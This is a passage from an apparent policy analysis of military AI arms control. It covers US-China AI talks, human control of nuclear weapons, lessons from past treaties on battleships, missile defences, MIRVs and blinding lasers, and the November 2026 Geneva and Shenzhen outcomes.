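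The incident channel has more basic gaps. Berkowitz notes that the two governments have not said what kind of incident would justify using it or what they would tell each other. EconoTimes adds that public statements do not explain who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. The 1963 memorandum on the Washington–Moscow hotline was much more specific.

The two governments may also disagree about what counts as an incident. Lonergan observes that China considers the security of the Communist Party's rule as well as international security when it assesses AI's risks. Chinese officials might therefore want a warning about an American model that spreads political material in China, which Washington would not regard as a security incident. Both governments would want to hear about an AI system that attacked the wrong network, but the country responsible would have to admit that it had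 such a system and had lost control of it. The other country would then have to decide whether to believe the explanation.

China's record with existing hotlines is another reason for doubt. In April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance aircraft near Hainan Island, and American diplomats spent hours trying to reach anyone in authority. The two defence ministries later set up a telephone link. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his counterpart, but China refused. Its defence ministry said the United States had not created a proper atmosphere for dialogue.

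The American and Chinese governments see military contacts differently. American officials want a hotline for the moments when relations are worst. China has often treated military contacts as a benefit of good relations and withdrawn them in protest. It cancelled several military dialogues in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In July 2024 it suspended nuclear arms control talks because of American weapons sales to the island. Judging by this record, China might not answer a hotline call during a crisis over Taiwan, which is one of the most likely occasions for an accident between Chinese and American autonomous weapons.

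An AI channel could work better than the older links if China needed it too. If a Chinese company lost control of a model, Beijing might urgently need to call Washington before American officials mistook the result for an attack. Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026) reports that Beijing welcomed the talks in September. China's interest in technical cooperation may help keep the channel open, but it could also lead Beijing to demand relief from American chip controls in return.

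CNAS thinks the talks are worthwhile despite China's "poor record" of keeping promises, such as a 2015 agreement on cybersecurity. Both governments agreed not to steal commercial secrets through computer networks, and American officials later accused China of breaking the agreement. CNAS points out that the United States already has rules for its own military AI and would lose little by discussing them, in response to the fear that it would restrain itself more than China. CNAS also argues that talks let Washington warn China how it would respond to particular actions. Both arguments justify holding talks, but neither justifies relying on a Chinese promise that the United States cannot check.

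### The other nuclear powers

In a June 2022 policy paper on defence AI, Britain promised that, however it used AI in its strategic systems, it would ensure that "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times". A few weeks later, Britain, France and the United States published a joint version of this promise in a paper for that year's review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries have given up the right to nuclear weapons. Neither paper ruled out using AI in nuclear command.

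Attempts to spread the broader wording have had mixed results. The United States included it in the first version of the Political Declaration on military AI in February 2023 but dropped it from the version that other governments endorsed that November. The blueprint from the September 2024 Seoul summit included it again, but China declined to endorse the blueprint. Two months later, Xi agreed with Biden on the narrower wording, which does not cover China's warning systems. China has not said that the word "informing" was the obstacle in Seoul, and it may have objected to other parts of the blueprint.

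By the end of 2024, Russia was the only permanent member of the UN Security Council that had not publicly made such a promise. It has unusual experience of automating nuclear command. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, meant to guarantee retaliation if an attack killed the country's leaders. By most accounts, officials would switch it on during a crisis. If it then detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the high command, it would give a small crew in a bunker the authority to launch.

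In that design, officials activate the system and the crew decides whether to fire, so a government could say that it kept the decision under human control. If it removed the crew, it could perhaps still say so by arguing that a leader had decided in advance what the machine should do. Neither the Biden–Xi wording nor Bessent's excludes such a standing order, which a leader would give hours or days before anyone knew whether there had been an attack.

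Countries without nuclear weapons have pressed for a wider commitment through the UN. In late 2025 the General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of putting AI into the command, control and communications of nuclear weapons. It called for human control over these systems as well as over the final order. More than 110 states voted for it, fewer than ten voted against, including the United States and Russia, and over 40 abstained.

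The United States had already promised human control in broad terms, so its vote against the resolution was not a rejection of that principle. But the resolution made the warning and communications systems of nuclear-armed states a matter for all UN members. A government that hopes to modernise those systems with AI has reason to resist this, and can argue that better software would reduce false alarms. States without nuclear weapons can answer that a mistaken launch would harm them too. They can easily win such votes, but the resolution does not bind nuclear-armed states.

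Russian President Vladimir Putin joined Trump and Xi in Shenzhen on the day they met, which gave the three countries their most recent opening to discuss the subject together. The leaders repeated that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks (Xinhua, *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace*, 2026). The declaration does not mention AI, but errors in warning software would fit naturally on the dialogue's agenda. They might be easier to discuss than cuts in warheads, which China refuses to negotiate with the other two because its arsenal is much smaller. Reuters reports that the leaders set no date for the dialogue, and that Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration.

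## Past limits on new weapons and their effect on arms races

Governments tried to limit new weapons long before AI, and their record is some of the best evidence of what diplomacy on military AI could achieve. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, surveyed attempts from ancient Indian laws against poisoned arrows to the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions. Of the 44 entries in their table, they rate 25 as successful or generally successful and six as failures. The rest were short-lived, collapsed after the Cold War, had partial results or left too little evidence to judge.

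### Which limits held

Scharre and Lamberth explain the outcomes by how desirable and feasible each limit was. Desirability depends on how horrible a weapon seems compared with its military value. Horror includes cruel injuries, harm to civilians and the danger of destabilising a crisis. Feasibility depends on whether states can define the limit clearly, comply with it in practice and check whether others comply, and on how many states have to agree.

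Military value matters most in whether states give up a weapon. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible than poison gas, but the nuclear powers have kept them because nothing else is as effective. Most armies have given up gas, although it has some military value. Soldiers who expect a gas attack must fight in masks, which make it harder to breathe, see and aim. In wartime, armies hold back mainly because they fear the enemy will reply in kind. Lamberth and Scharre, in their later article, cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between 1900 and 1991, in which a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other. It made little difference whether an agreement was legally binding.

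Complete bans have held better than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. Three entries in the 2022 table are rules that limited how a weapon could be used but kept it legal. The rules on submarines and landmines failed, and those on incendiary weapons had mixed results. The duty to surface and warn merchant ships was especially dangerous for German submarines in the First World War, because Britain had armed those ships and told their crews to treat any approaching submarine as hostile. Restraint on bombing cities in the Second World War broke down in August 1940, when German aircraft strayed off course and accidentally bombed central London, and Britain bombed Berlin in reply.

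This is discouraging for the Geneva text on autonomous weapons, which mostly restricts use. A rule that allows a drone at the front but not over a town is closer to the rules on submarines in 1914 than to the ban on poison gas. Software that mistook a bus for a tank could also end restraint by accident, as the stray bombers did.

Most arms treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union held for years, even though their rules were very complicated. Scharre and Lamberth give two reasons for this exception: only two governments had to agree, and the treaties limited what they built and deployed in peacetime, when commanders are under less pressure to cheat.

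### How much the survey can prove

The table has 44 entries but fewer independent cases. Four treaties that created nuclear-free zones appear in two entries, and several other entries cover limits on poison or gas. Scharre and Lamberth think that success in limiting one weapon makes success with a similar one more likely, so the outcomes are linked.

Some of the successes were easy. The bans on weapons in Antarctica and on the moon, and on nuclear weapons on the seabed, all held, but few generals had wanted to put weapons there. The table also leaves out weapons that nobody tried to limit, so it probably makes arms control look more successful than it has been.

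The criterion of horror is hard to test. Scharre and Lamberth concede that it is not obvious why blinding a soldier is worse than killing him, or why armies should avoid the expanding bullets that police forces use every day. If the main evidence that people found a weapon horrible is that governments banned it, horror cannot explain the ban.

Ratings also go out of date. The survey rates the Mine Ban Treaty as generally successful, but Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since left it because they fear a Russian attack. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026.

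Scharre and Lamberth call an agreement successful if it restrains what states build, deploy or use. This definition is the greatest weakness of their analysis for understanding arms races, because an agreement can meet it while rivals compete just as hard in areas it does not cover. Only the rivals' later behavior can show whether this happened.

### Battleships and cruisers

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all planning large battleship fleets, and only the United States could comfortably afford one. Naval spending took up 32% of Japan's budget in the 1922 fiscal year, compared with 12% in the United States and 9% in Britain (Fanning, *Peace and Disarmament*, 1994). The three governments met France and Italy in Washington in November 1921, mainly to save money.

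The *Treaty Between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States*, signed in February 1922 and reprinted by the UK Foreign Office (1924), limited capital ships, meaning battleships and battle cruisers. It allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons, and with a few exceptions no country could start building one for ten years. The powers also had to scrap existing ships by sinking them, breaking them up or turning them into targets.

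The treaty did not provide for inspectors. Each government had to tell the others when it began and finished a replacement ship, and report the ship's weight and dimensions. Foreign agents could check much of this from outside the shipyard.

Charles Evans Hughes, the US secretary of state, said that the Washington Naval Treaty "ends, absolutely ends, the race in competition of naval armaments." But the treaty did not limit the number of cruisers, the smaller warships that scouted for battle fleets and protected trade. France had insisted on 90,000 tons of submarines, and Britain then refused to limit the cruisers and destroyers it would need to fight them. The negotiators could agree only to limit each cruiser to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns.

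That maximum soon became the standard design. By 1927 the British Empire was building 13 cruisers with eight-inch guns and Japan was building or planning eight, according to Braisted (1991), in *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones*. The United States had authorised eight and started two. A conference in Geneva failed that summer because the Americans and British could not agree on cruisers. By February 1929 the United States had built, started or authorised 23 cruisers with eight-inch guns. A treaty signed in London in 1930 limited cruisers too, but it was harder to check because it covered several classes of ship of different weights. Japan exceeded the limits on its cruisers while the treaties were still in force, and announced in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty.

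The limit on battleships did restrain shipbuilding. The American delegation's naval advisers had wanted a fleet of 820,000 tons and had to accept 525,000, and all three leading navies abandoned ships they had planned or begun. Lack of money also contributed, since Hughes doubted that Congress would pay for the full programme. But lack of money had not stopped any government before 1922, and each found it much easier to stop once its rivals had agreed to do the same.

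It is less clear that the treaty caused the competition in cruisers. American admirals had asked for ten 10,000-ton cruisers in 1920, before the conference met. But once navies could not build battleships, cruisers became more important, and the agreed maximum gave every designer the same target. The American battleship fleet was 295,000 tons smaller than the advisers had wanted, while by 1929 the country's existing and authorised cruisers came to just over 300,000 tons. Some of those cruisers would have existed anyway, so the comparison exaggerates how much of the competition moved to cruisers, but it does suggest that much of the saving was temporary.

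The negotiators also misjudged which ships would matter. According to a US Navy history, navies in 1922 had nearly filled their battleship allowances but had barely used their allowances for aircraft carriers. The treaty also let each power convert two battleship hulls into large carriers. By 1941 Japan was well ahead in carriers, which proved more important than battleships in the Second World War.

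### Missile defences

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, writing in its preamble that doing so would be "a substantial factor in curbing the race in strategic offensive arms".

Suppose a country wants to be sure that 200 of its nuclear warheads would reach their targets, and each enemy interceptor stops one warhead. The country needs 300 warheads if the enemy has 100 interceptors, but 1,200 if the enemy has 1,000. Capping interceptors at 100 removes the reason to build the extra 900 warheads.

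The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed the United States and the Soviet Union to each defend two sites, the capital and one missile field, with up to 100 interceptors at each site, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017). The sites had to be at least 1,300 kilometres apart so that together they could not protect a whole region. The treaty also banned defences based at sea, in the air or in space. The two governments later lowered each side's limit from 200 interceptors to 100, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*. They checked compliance with their own satellites and other intelligence, without inspectors.

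Neither country built a nationwide defence while the treaty lasted. At first this may have been mostly because they had little interest in building one. The technology was expensive and easy to overwhelm, and the United States shut its only site, in North Dakota, within months of finishing it in 1975, although the treaty allowed the site to stay open.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty had a clearer effect in the 1980s. President Ronald Reagan wanted a missile defence based partly in space, and his administration argued for a looser reading of the treaty that would permit more testing. In 1987 Congress refused to fund tests that broke the traditional reading. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems (ABM Treaty)*, the United States announced its withdrawal in 2001 because it wanted protection against long-range missiles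 from North Korea and Iran, which had never been parties, and the treaty ended on 13 June 2002.

Events after 2002 only partly support the reasoning in the preamble. The United States and Russia kept reducing their deployed warheads under new treaties, but the new American defences were far too small to stop a Russian attack, so Russia had little need for more warheads. In 2018 President Putin presented several new types of nuclear weapon and said Russia had developed them in response to the American withdrawal.

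### Missiles with several warheads

On the day they signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union also signed a five-year Interim Agreement on offensive missiles. The two agreements are known as SALT I, after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. The Interim Agreement roughly froze the number of launchers. It allowed the United States 1,054 land-based intercontinental missiles and 44 missile submarines, and the Soviet Union 1,618 missiles and 62 submarines, according to a US Department of Defense history.

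The agreement did not limit bombers or the number of warheads on each missile. American engineers had already developed multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which allowed one missile to send several warheads to different targets. Satellite images could show the number of silos but not the number of warheads on each missile.

The United States therefore stayed within its launcher limit while greatly increasing its number of warheads. For example, it fitted 550 of its land-based missiles with three warheads each, raising their total from 550 warheads to 1,650. According to rounded US government estimates, which include weapons carried by bombers, the US and Soviet arsenals each grew by more than half in seven years.

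| Strategic nuclear warheads | 1972 | 1979 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | About 5,700 | About 9,200 |
| Soviet Union | About 2,500 | About 5,000 |

The new missiles also weakened crisis stability. If two countries have 1,000 single-warhead missiles each, and an attacker needs two warheads to be confident of destroying one silo, the attacker must use all its missiles to destroy 500, leaving it with none and its victim with 500. If each missile carries three warheads, the attacker can destroy all 1,000 of the enemy's missiles with 667 of its own and have 333 left. Both countries would then have a reason to fire first, even though neither had added a launcher.

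SALT I's omission of limits on multiple warheads was partly deliberate. President Richard Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger could not afford to match the Soviet Union in launchers. They hoped multiple warheads would restore the American lead, but they underestimated how soon the Soviet Union would have them too. *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, a study based on American sources, concludes that SALT I spurred the arms race and led to a sizable build-up.

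The United States began deploying MIRVs in 1970, so the 1972 agreement did not start the programme. It did make adding warheads to each missile more attractive, because it barred adding missiles.

The launcher limits probably restrained the Soviet Union more than the United States. The United States had not increased its missile force since 1967, so its ceiling mostly formalized a decision it had already made. The Soviet Union had been adding about 200 land-based missiles a year, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*. Continuing at that rate would have added about 1,000 more over the agreement's five years, though nobody knows whether the Soviet Union would have done so.

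Engineers developed MIRVs partly to overwhelm missile defences. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, signed as part of SALT I, limited those defences. The United States might then have stopped deploying MIRVs, but it continued because they also let it threaten more targets. Limiting defences therefore did little to slow the arms race while this second motive remained.

### Blinding lasers

By the early 1990s, several armies could have fielded lasers that permanently blinded soldiers. A Chinese company was advertising a portable laser that could damage eyesight from kilometres away, and the US Army was developing a rifle-mounted laser. The Pentagon cancelled the American weapon in October 1995, the same month the CCW parties adopted their protocol.

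The protocol covers only lasers designed to blind people permanently. Armies may still use lasers to measure distance, guide bombs or dazzle people temporarily, even though such lasers can sometimes cause lasting harm. The parties defined the weapon by its intended effect rather than its power, so they did not have to predict how the technology would develop. Engineers might soon have found a way around a power limit.

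The protocol has no inspections, and inspectors would find it hard to judge compliance by examining a laser, since the same device might dazzle at one distance and blind at another. Even so, no army is known to have fielded blinding lasers as a standard weapon. Rivals kept developing lasers for other purposes, including destroying drones.

The cancelled American programme suggests that some armies were interested in blinding lasers and that pressure for a ban helped to change their minds. But they gave up very little, since they could still use a dazzler to put a soldier out of the fight temporarily, and could still shoot him. Scharre and Lamberth think blinding lasers would have had some military value and attribute the ban's success partly to how narrow it is. Most likely, the protocol was enough to dissuade armies that were only mildly interested, which is little evidence of whether they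 would give up a weapon they badly wanted.

The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof argued in 2015 that the laser ban was a poor precedent for banning autonomous weapons. The ban's test, which is based on what a weapon's designers intended, would also transfer badly. It works for lasers because a weapon meant to blind people has few other uses, but for autonomous weapons it would create the loophole that Ireland warned about in Geneva. The chair's reading, based on what a weapon can do, closes that loophole but covers many more of the weapons that armies want.

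### What military AI shares with these cases

Autonomous weapons lack several of the features that made the earlier limits workable.

| | Battleships | Missile defences | Nuclear missiles | Blinding lasers | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could rivals count them? | Yes | Yes | Launchers, but not warheads | No | Large craft, but not their software |
| States that had to agree | Five | Two | Two | Many | Many |
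| Did armed forces rely on them? | Heavily | Very little | Heavily | No | Already in Ukraine |
| What the limit measured | Tons | Interceptors and sites | Launchers | Intended effect | Still disputed |

The CCW parties banned blinding lasers before armies depended on them, but it is largely too late to do the same for small drones. Russia and Ukraine use targeting software because it hits far more often than a pilot whose radio link is jammed. By Scharre and Lamberth's criteria, that makes a ban much less desirable to any army that expects jamming. The Red Cross proposal to ban only autonomous weapons that target people is closer to the laser protocol, because it is narrower and would still let armies use autonomous weapons against tanks and radars. It would still require armies to give up more than the laser protocol did, because every army wants to be able to hit enemy infantry.

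Scharre and Lamberth point out that states have often regulated particular uses of a general technology. The governments that limited battleships, for example, did not try to limit steel or steam engines. A rule of "no AI" could never be as clear as "no gas", because so many ordinary tools use AI. According to Scharre and Lamberth, limits on aircraft and submarines failed because of how armed forces fought with them, rather than because they were hard to define. Most governments would find it harder to agree on what counts as an autonomous drone than on what counts as a submarine.

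AI chips are more like the missiles that SALT I limited. Inspectors could count chips in a data centre as satellites counted silos, but developers keep finding ways to get more from each chip. At the pace once seen in image recognition, a country with a fixed number of chips could do sixteen times as much after three years. To keep AI capabilities from growing as warhead numbers did under SALT I, a limit on chips would have to fall over time or cover what developers do with them.

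The small number of parties is an advantage in limiting AI in nuclear command. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, and the United States, Russia and China own the great majority of these weapons, so an agreement among the three would cover most of the danger. However, satellites cannot see warning software as they can an interceptor site. The US withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 also shows how a treaty between two powers can fail because of what other countries do. An American president might hesitate to limit nuclear AI with China alone if Russia were free to use it.

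A limit on large uncrewed warships would be the closest match to the Washington treaty. Few countries can build them, rivals can count them in harbour, and their cost gives governments a reason to agree to stop building them. Judging by the 1920s, navies would probably then build the largest vessel the treaty left unlimited, so negotiators should look closely at that vessel.

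## How the two approaches help and hinder each other

Most campaigners want a treaty on autonomous weapons to protect civilians, but Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, wanted one to prevent arms races and accidental wars. If they are right, the technology-focused approach could achieve the goal of the arms-race-focused approach. Altmann, a physicist, and Sauer, a political scientist, both belong to an academic group that campaigns for limits on military robots.

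### A ban for the sake of stability

Altmann and Sauer begin their argument about arms races with how easily autonomous weapons could spread. Nuclear weapons require ore, centrifuges and a large state programme, whereas autonomy is mostly software, which anyone can copy or steal. The number of countries with armed drones rose from two in 2001 to ten in 2016, and Altmann and Sauer thought that any country able to build such drones could also give them simple software for choosing targets. If one leading power fielded autonomous weapons, others would soon follow.

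Their argument about crises concerns speed, as in the chance encounter between two navies' boats. If two rivals station swarms of drones close together, a swarm that waits for a person to decide may not survive an attack. Its software therefore has to react within a fraction of a second, and it might mistake a glint of sunlight for a rocket flame.

Something similar happened in commerce in April 2011, when two booksellers' pricing programs reacted to each other until an out-of-print biology textbook cost $23.7 million on Amazon. Automated trading also contributed to the sudden fall in American share prices in May 2010. The market's safety mechanisms suspended trading then, but nobody has the authority to suspend a battle between two states. During the Cold War, officers who received a false alarm of a missile attack usually had ten to thirty minutes to check it.

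Altmann and Sauer also expected deliberate attacks to become more common. Swarms put none of the attacker's soldiers at risk, can be cheap, and are hard to stop because they come from many directions. They could attack missile launchers, radars and antennas. Even if an attacker doubted that such a strike would work, the possibility of one would make nuclear-armed rivals more nervous. A ban on deploying and using autonomous weapons would keep fighting slow enough for people to intervene, and they concluded that "some remainder of human slowness is a good thing."

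The war in Ukraine supports Altmann and Sauer's forecast that autonomous weapons would spread quickly between rivals. It is weak evidence about crises, because Russia and Ukraine were already at war. Altmann and Sauer also accepted that the escalation spiral they describe requires both sides to have autonomous weapons.

Even if autonomous weapons do threaten stability between states, the rules under discussion in Geneva would remove little of that danger. The laws of war would permit two navies' uncrewed boats to destroy each other on the open sea, where they could do so without endangering civilians. The Red Cross proposal would limit autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, but these include mobile missile launchers and early-warning radars. A treaty could therefore protect civilians very well and still allow the attacks that nuclear-armed states fear most.

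### When rivalry blocks a limit

In March 2016, US Deputy Defense Secretary Bob Work said the United States would not let machines decide to kill, except where events moved too fast for people to react. He added that the country might face a competitor "more willing to delegate authority to machines than we are" and would then have to decide how to compete.

A simple game shows why he was worried. Two states each choose whether their weapons may fire without a person's approval. The invented scores below are for one state, and higher is better.

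| | Rival requires approval | Rival lets machines fire |
|---|---|---|
| This state requires approval | 3 | 0 |
| This state lets machines fire | 4 | 1 |

Whatever the rival does, the state gains a point by letting its machines fire. The rival faces the same choice, so both end up with 1 instead of the 3 they would get if both held back. An agreement helps only if the rival is likely enough to detect cheating. Let *q* be the chance that the rival notices a breach in time and responds in kind. Cheating is then worth *q* + 4(1 − *q*), or 4 − 3*q*, which is less than the 3 from complying if *q* is above one third.

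Rivalry alone therefore does not prevent limits. The naval powers of 1922 and the superpowers of 1972 were rivals that agreed to limits, but they could see each other's shipyards and silos. An army can rarely see whether its rival's drones are authorized to fire without human approval, so *q* is low until the fighting starts.

Limits also fail when a government expects to win the race. Péczeli wrote in 2024 that Russia and China were unlikely to negotiate while they believed they could outcompete the United States. The United States was proposing mutual restraint at the time, but it has since voted against UN resolutions on military AI and autonomous weapons. Seth (2026) reported Treasury Secretary Bessent's view that the country's "biggest risk" on AI is China getting ahead. A government that holds this view will be reluctant to accept any limit that might slow it down.

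### What a limit leaves out

When treaties limited battleships in the 1920s and missile launchers in the 1970s, competition moved to cruisers and warheads. After a ban on autonomous weapons, armies would probably spend more on software that finds a target and gives a person seconds to approve the strike. Such a brief review would do little to protect a civilian whom the software had mistaken for a soldier. It might still help stability, since even a short pause would prevent two swarms from fighting entirely at machine speed.

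Limits on autonomous weapons would probably also shift competition to defensive weapons. Altmann and Sauer distinguish autonomous weapons from "automatic" ones, such as ship guns that shoot down incoming missiles, but they admit the boundary is blurred. Some automatic systems already fire back at the source of an attack. A navy that could not have autonomous attack boats might extend the range of its automatic defences until a rival could no longer tell them from autonomous weapons.

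Péczeli identifies another drawback of treaties, unrelated to cheating or loopholes. After the Washington Naval Treaty, she writes, the United States and Britain expected further agreements, did not build up to their permitted limits and underfunded their fleets, which weakened their ability to deter Japan in the 1930s. The Depression also squeezed naval budgets, so the treaty was only partly to blame. Still, a government that signed a ban on autonomous weapons might find it harder to get money for defences against them.

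### Export controls and trust

According to Péczeli, China regards American invitations to discuss strategic stability as a plot to make it more vulnerable and limit its military modernisation. Export controls openly meant to hold back Chinese AI give it more reason to think so.

The evidence that the controls have damaged talks is thin. Chinese officials complained about them in May 2024, at the only Biden-era US-China meeting on AI. But Beijing refused or suspended military and nuclear talks between 2022 and 2024 because of disputes over Taiwan and the US downing of a Chinese balloon.

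The events of November 2026 are a better test. *AI Chip Dispute And Expiring Trade Truce Cloud Trump's Shenzhen Summit* (Scott, 2026) reports that on the 16th the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and that the chip dispute threatened to overshadow the coming summit. Trump and Xi still met on the 19th and, according to Bessent, agreed on human involvement in military decisions.

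The controls did not stop the two governments from agreeing on a principle that required little of either. They could more easily prevent an agreement on something like data centre inspections, because China would have to worry that American inspectors were looking for the next thing to restrict. Nobody has tested this, since neither government has proposed such inspections to the other.

Controls might also help talks, because Washington could offer to relax them. Péczeli considers a strategy of gaining an advantage first and then negotiating from strength, though she doubts that voters would support building up an advantage only to trade it away. The offer may also be losing value. If Chinese firms learn to manage without American chips, Beijing will not accept much in return for permission to buy more.

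Russia and China also belong to some of the international arrangements that restrict exports of nuclear and missile technology. Péczeli warns that Western governments must weigh controls aimed at these two countries against the need to keep those arrangements working.

### The case for leaving development free

Péczeli would constrain only the most destabilising applications of military AI and leave its development unrestricted, because great powers will not give it up and inspectors cannot count most of it. She is most concerned about uses that could make a government think its nuclear forces were under attack.

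She suggests, for example, that states promise not to launch cyber operations against each other's nuclear forces or nuclear command and control. Nobody could verify the promise, so she would rely on the threat of a response in kind. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment have proposed that the United States, Russia and China also keep their satellites at least 700 kilometres from one another's early-warning satellites in high orbits. A satellite drifting one degree of longitude a day along the geostationary orbit would need almost a day to cross such a zone, giving the other side time to ask what it was doing.

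The best reply is in an article Altmann and Sauer wrote seven years earlier. They point out that a ban on autonomous weapons, like the protocol on blinding lasers, would prohibit a military practice rather than a technology. Their proposed ban covers deployment and use, although they see valid arguments for adding development and testing. On this view, letting machines attack without human approval is one of the destabilising applications that Péczeli wants to constrain.

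Supporters of her approach cannot dismiss a ban merely because it is hard to verify, since her promise about cyber operations is hard to verify too. Altmann and Sauer suggest fitting each weapon with a recorder instead of inspecting its software, so that investigators could check after a suspicious attack whether a person had been in control.

The remaining disagreement is about how much states give up by accepting limits. A state that promises not to hack nuclear command systems gives up something it would be very dangerous to do anyway, whereas an army that gives up autonomous drones may lose battles whenever the enemy jams its radios. Péczeli's measures are therefore much more likely to survive a war, and her position is stronger for small drones at the front. It is weaker for swarms that could reach missile launchers or track submarines, because these are destabilising by her own standard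 and governments could restrict them more easily now than after their navies have come to depend on them.

### Humanitarian or security arguments

Campaigners also have to decide which of these dangers to talk about. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots first emphasised that machines could not reliably tell soldiers from civilians. This focus suited a movement that had learned from the campaigns against landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers.

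In articles published in 2019 and 2021, Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer, who also co-wrote the stability argument, called this strategy a poor fit because the campaign would lose its main argument if better sensors and software could one day distinguish civilians well enough, which they thought possible. They advised campaigners to put human dignity first, arguing that it is wrong to let a machine decide who dies, however accurate it is. They also favoured a general duty to keep weapons under human control, which would avoid having to define a forbidden class of weapon.

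An appeal to dignity cannot become obsolete, but it is unlikely to persuade a defence ministry that expects autonomous weapons to win battles. A security argument concerns the ministry's interests, and it also applies to machines that do not kill people and to software that only speeds up decisions, neither of which raises the question of dignity so directly. But anyone who argues from security must take military advantages seriously, and may have to accept autonomous weapons in air defence or in combat between drones.

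Humanitarian arguments have persuaded many governments. In April 2017, 19 supported a preventive ban. By November 2026, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 in favour of a binding instrument, though this is a broader demand than a ban, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Most of the countries that lead in the technology have not joined them.

A security argument would not necessarily have brought them in. Pakistan makes one, but it expects to be behind its rival. A government that expects to be ahead can take the same argument as a reason to hurry. The security case seems most likely to persuade leading powers when it concerns dangers they would face even if they were ahead, such as a false alarm or a clash between two swarms.

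The choice of argument also affects what a treaty would cover. Because governments took the subject to a forum for the laws of war, the resulting text is about complying with those laws. This is partly why it contains so little about uncrewed boats in a crisis.

### Geneva and Shenzhen compared

The two outcomes of November 2026 came two days apart, and both concerned the role of people in the use of force.

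| | Geneva decision, 21 November | Shenzhen understanding, 19 November |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | All 128 parties to the CCW, including the United States, Russia and China | The United States and China |
| Object | An instrument on autonomous weapons, for an expert group to develop by 2028 | Human involvement in major military operations that use AI |
| Legal force | None yet; the form of the instrument is open | None stated; there is no published joint text |
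| Verification | None agreed | None announced |
| Main omissions | Decision-support software, nuclear warning systems, encounters between rival forces | Every other country, the meaning of "major" and "involved", rules for accidents |

The description of Shenzhen is Bessent's, and the Chinese account from Xinhua does not confirm it.

The two outcomes overlap very little, so neither makes the other unnecessary. A drone that autonomously destroys one tank falls within the Geneva talks but is probably too small an event for the Shenzhen understanding. If software plans an air campaign and a general approves it, the Shenzhen understanding applies and permits the campaign, but the Geneva text does not cover it.

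A bilateral understanding can prepare the way for a wider rule. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of what became the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in 1990 they agreed to destroy most of their chemical weapons, three years before other countries joined them in signing a global ban. In both cases the two powers had worked out exact terms that others could examine. Shenzhen has produced no comparable terms, so for now diplomats in Geneva can use only the principle.

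An American diplomat might also use the understanding as an excuse, telling the expert group in 2027 that the leading powers have already dealt with the matter between themselves. The understanding did not affect the November decision in this way. The United States had voted against the UN resolution in October and circulated its case for a non-binding document on 4 November, two weeks before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Løvold's account of the final nights in Geneva does not mention that meeting. Supporters of a treaty can use the understanding too, by asking why a rule that Washington accepts for major operations should not become law.

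### Why Washington said yes to one and no to the other

The stated reasons concern each forum separately. In Geneva, the United States cited flexibility, autonomy's benefits for civilians and the lack of a proven need for new law. On Shenzhen, AsiaOne reports that Bessent said keeping people involved in major operations had "nothing to do with competition". He described the American lead in AI as the best defence against Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

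Everything beyond this is inference. The most likely explanation is that the Shenzhen principle requires almost nothing new, since Pentagon policy already requires human judgement over the use of force, whereas a treaty might restrict weapons that the Pentagon is buying. This would also explain why the United States accepted the expert group's text in September. It agreed to a role for people in both Geneva and Shenzhen, provided that the commitment was not legally binding.

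But the burden of commitments cannot be the whole explanation, because the United States also turned down the voluntary A Coruña declaration and voted against non-binding UN talks. It seems to dislike large forums in which other governments can interpret its promises and criticise its conduct. In Shenzhen, it dealt with only one other party, and there was no agreed text to interpret.

A third possibility is that nobody in Washington compared the two because different officials handled them. The treasury secretary spoke for the government on Shenzhen, after AI entered the relationship through trade talks, while diplomats handled autonomous weapons in Geneva. Even so, their positions were consistent with Trump's own resistance to curbs on AI, which The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported from the September summit.

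### Combining the measures

Several specialists have proposed combining the two approaches. In the 2021 study that proposed incident rules for autonomous systems, Horowitz and Scharre also suggested that nuclear powers commit to strict human control of launches and keep nuclear weapons off uncrewed vehicles. Incident rules would make it less likely that a collision between two boats leads to a crisis. If a crisis still occurred, the commitment on launches would ensure that a person decided whether to launch. Keeping nuclear weapons off uncrewed vehicles would be harder to agree on, because Russia has announced a nuclear-armed underwater drone called Poseidon.

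That combination would still leave nuclear forces open to attack by autonomous weapons. Altmann and Sauer considered an agreement among the major powers to limit encounters between swarms and to put nuclear weapons off limits as targets. They thought it would require giving up too much military capability for any state with autonomous weapons to accept. Their doubt is reasonable for swarms but less convincing for nuclear targets, since an army that spared them could still use autonomous weapons against everything else.

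| Measure | Who would have to agree | What it adds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
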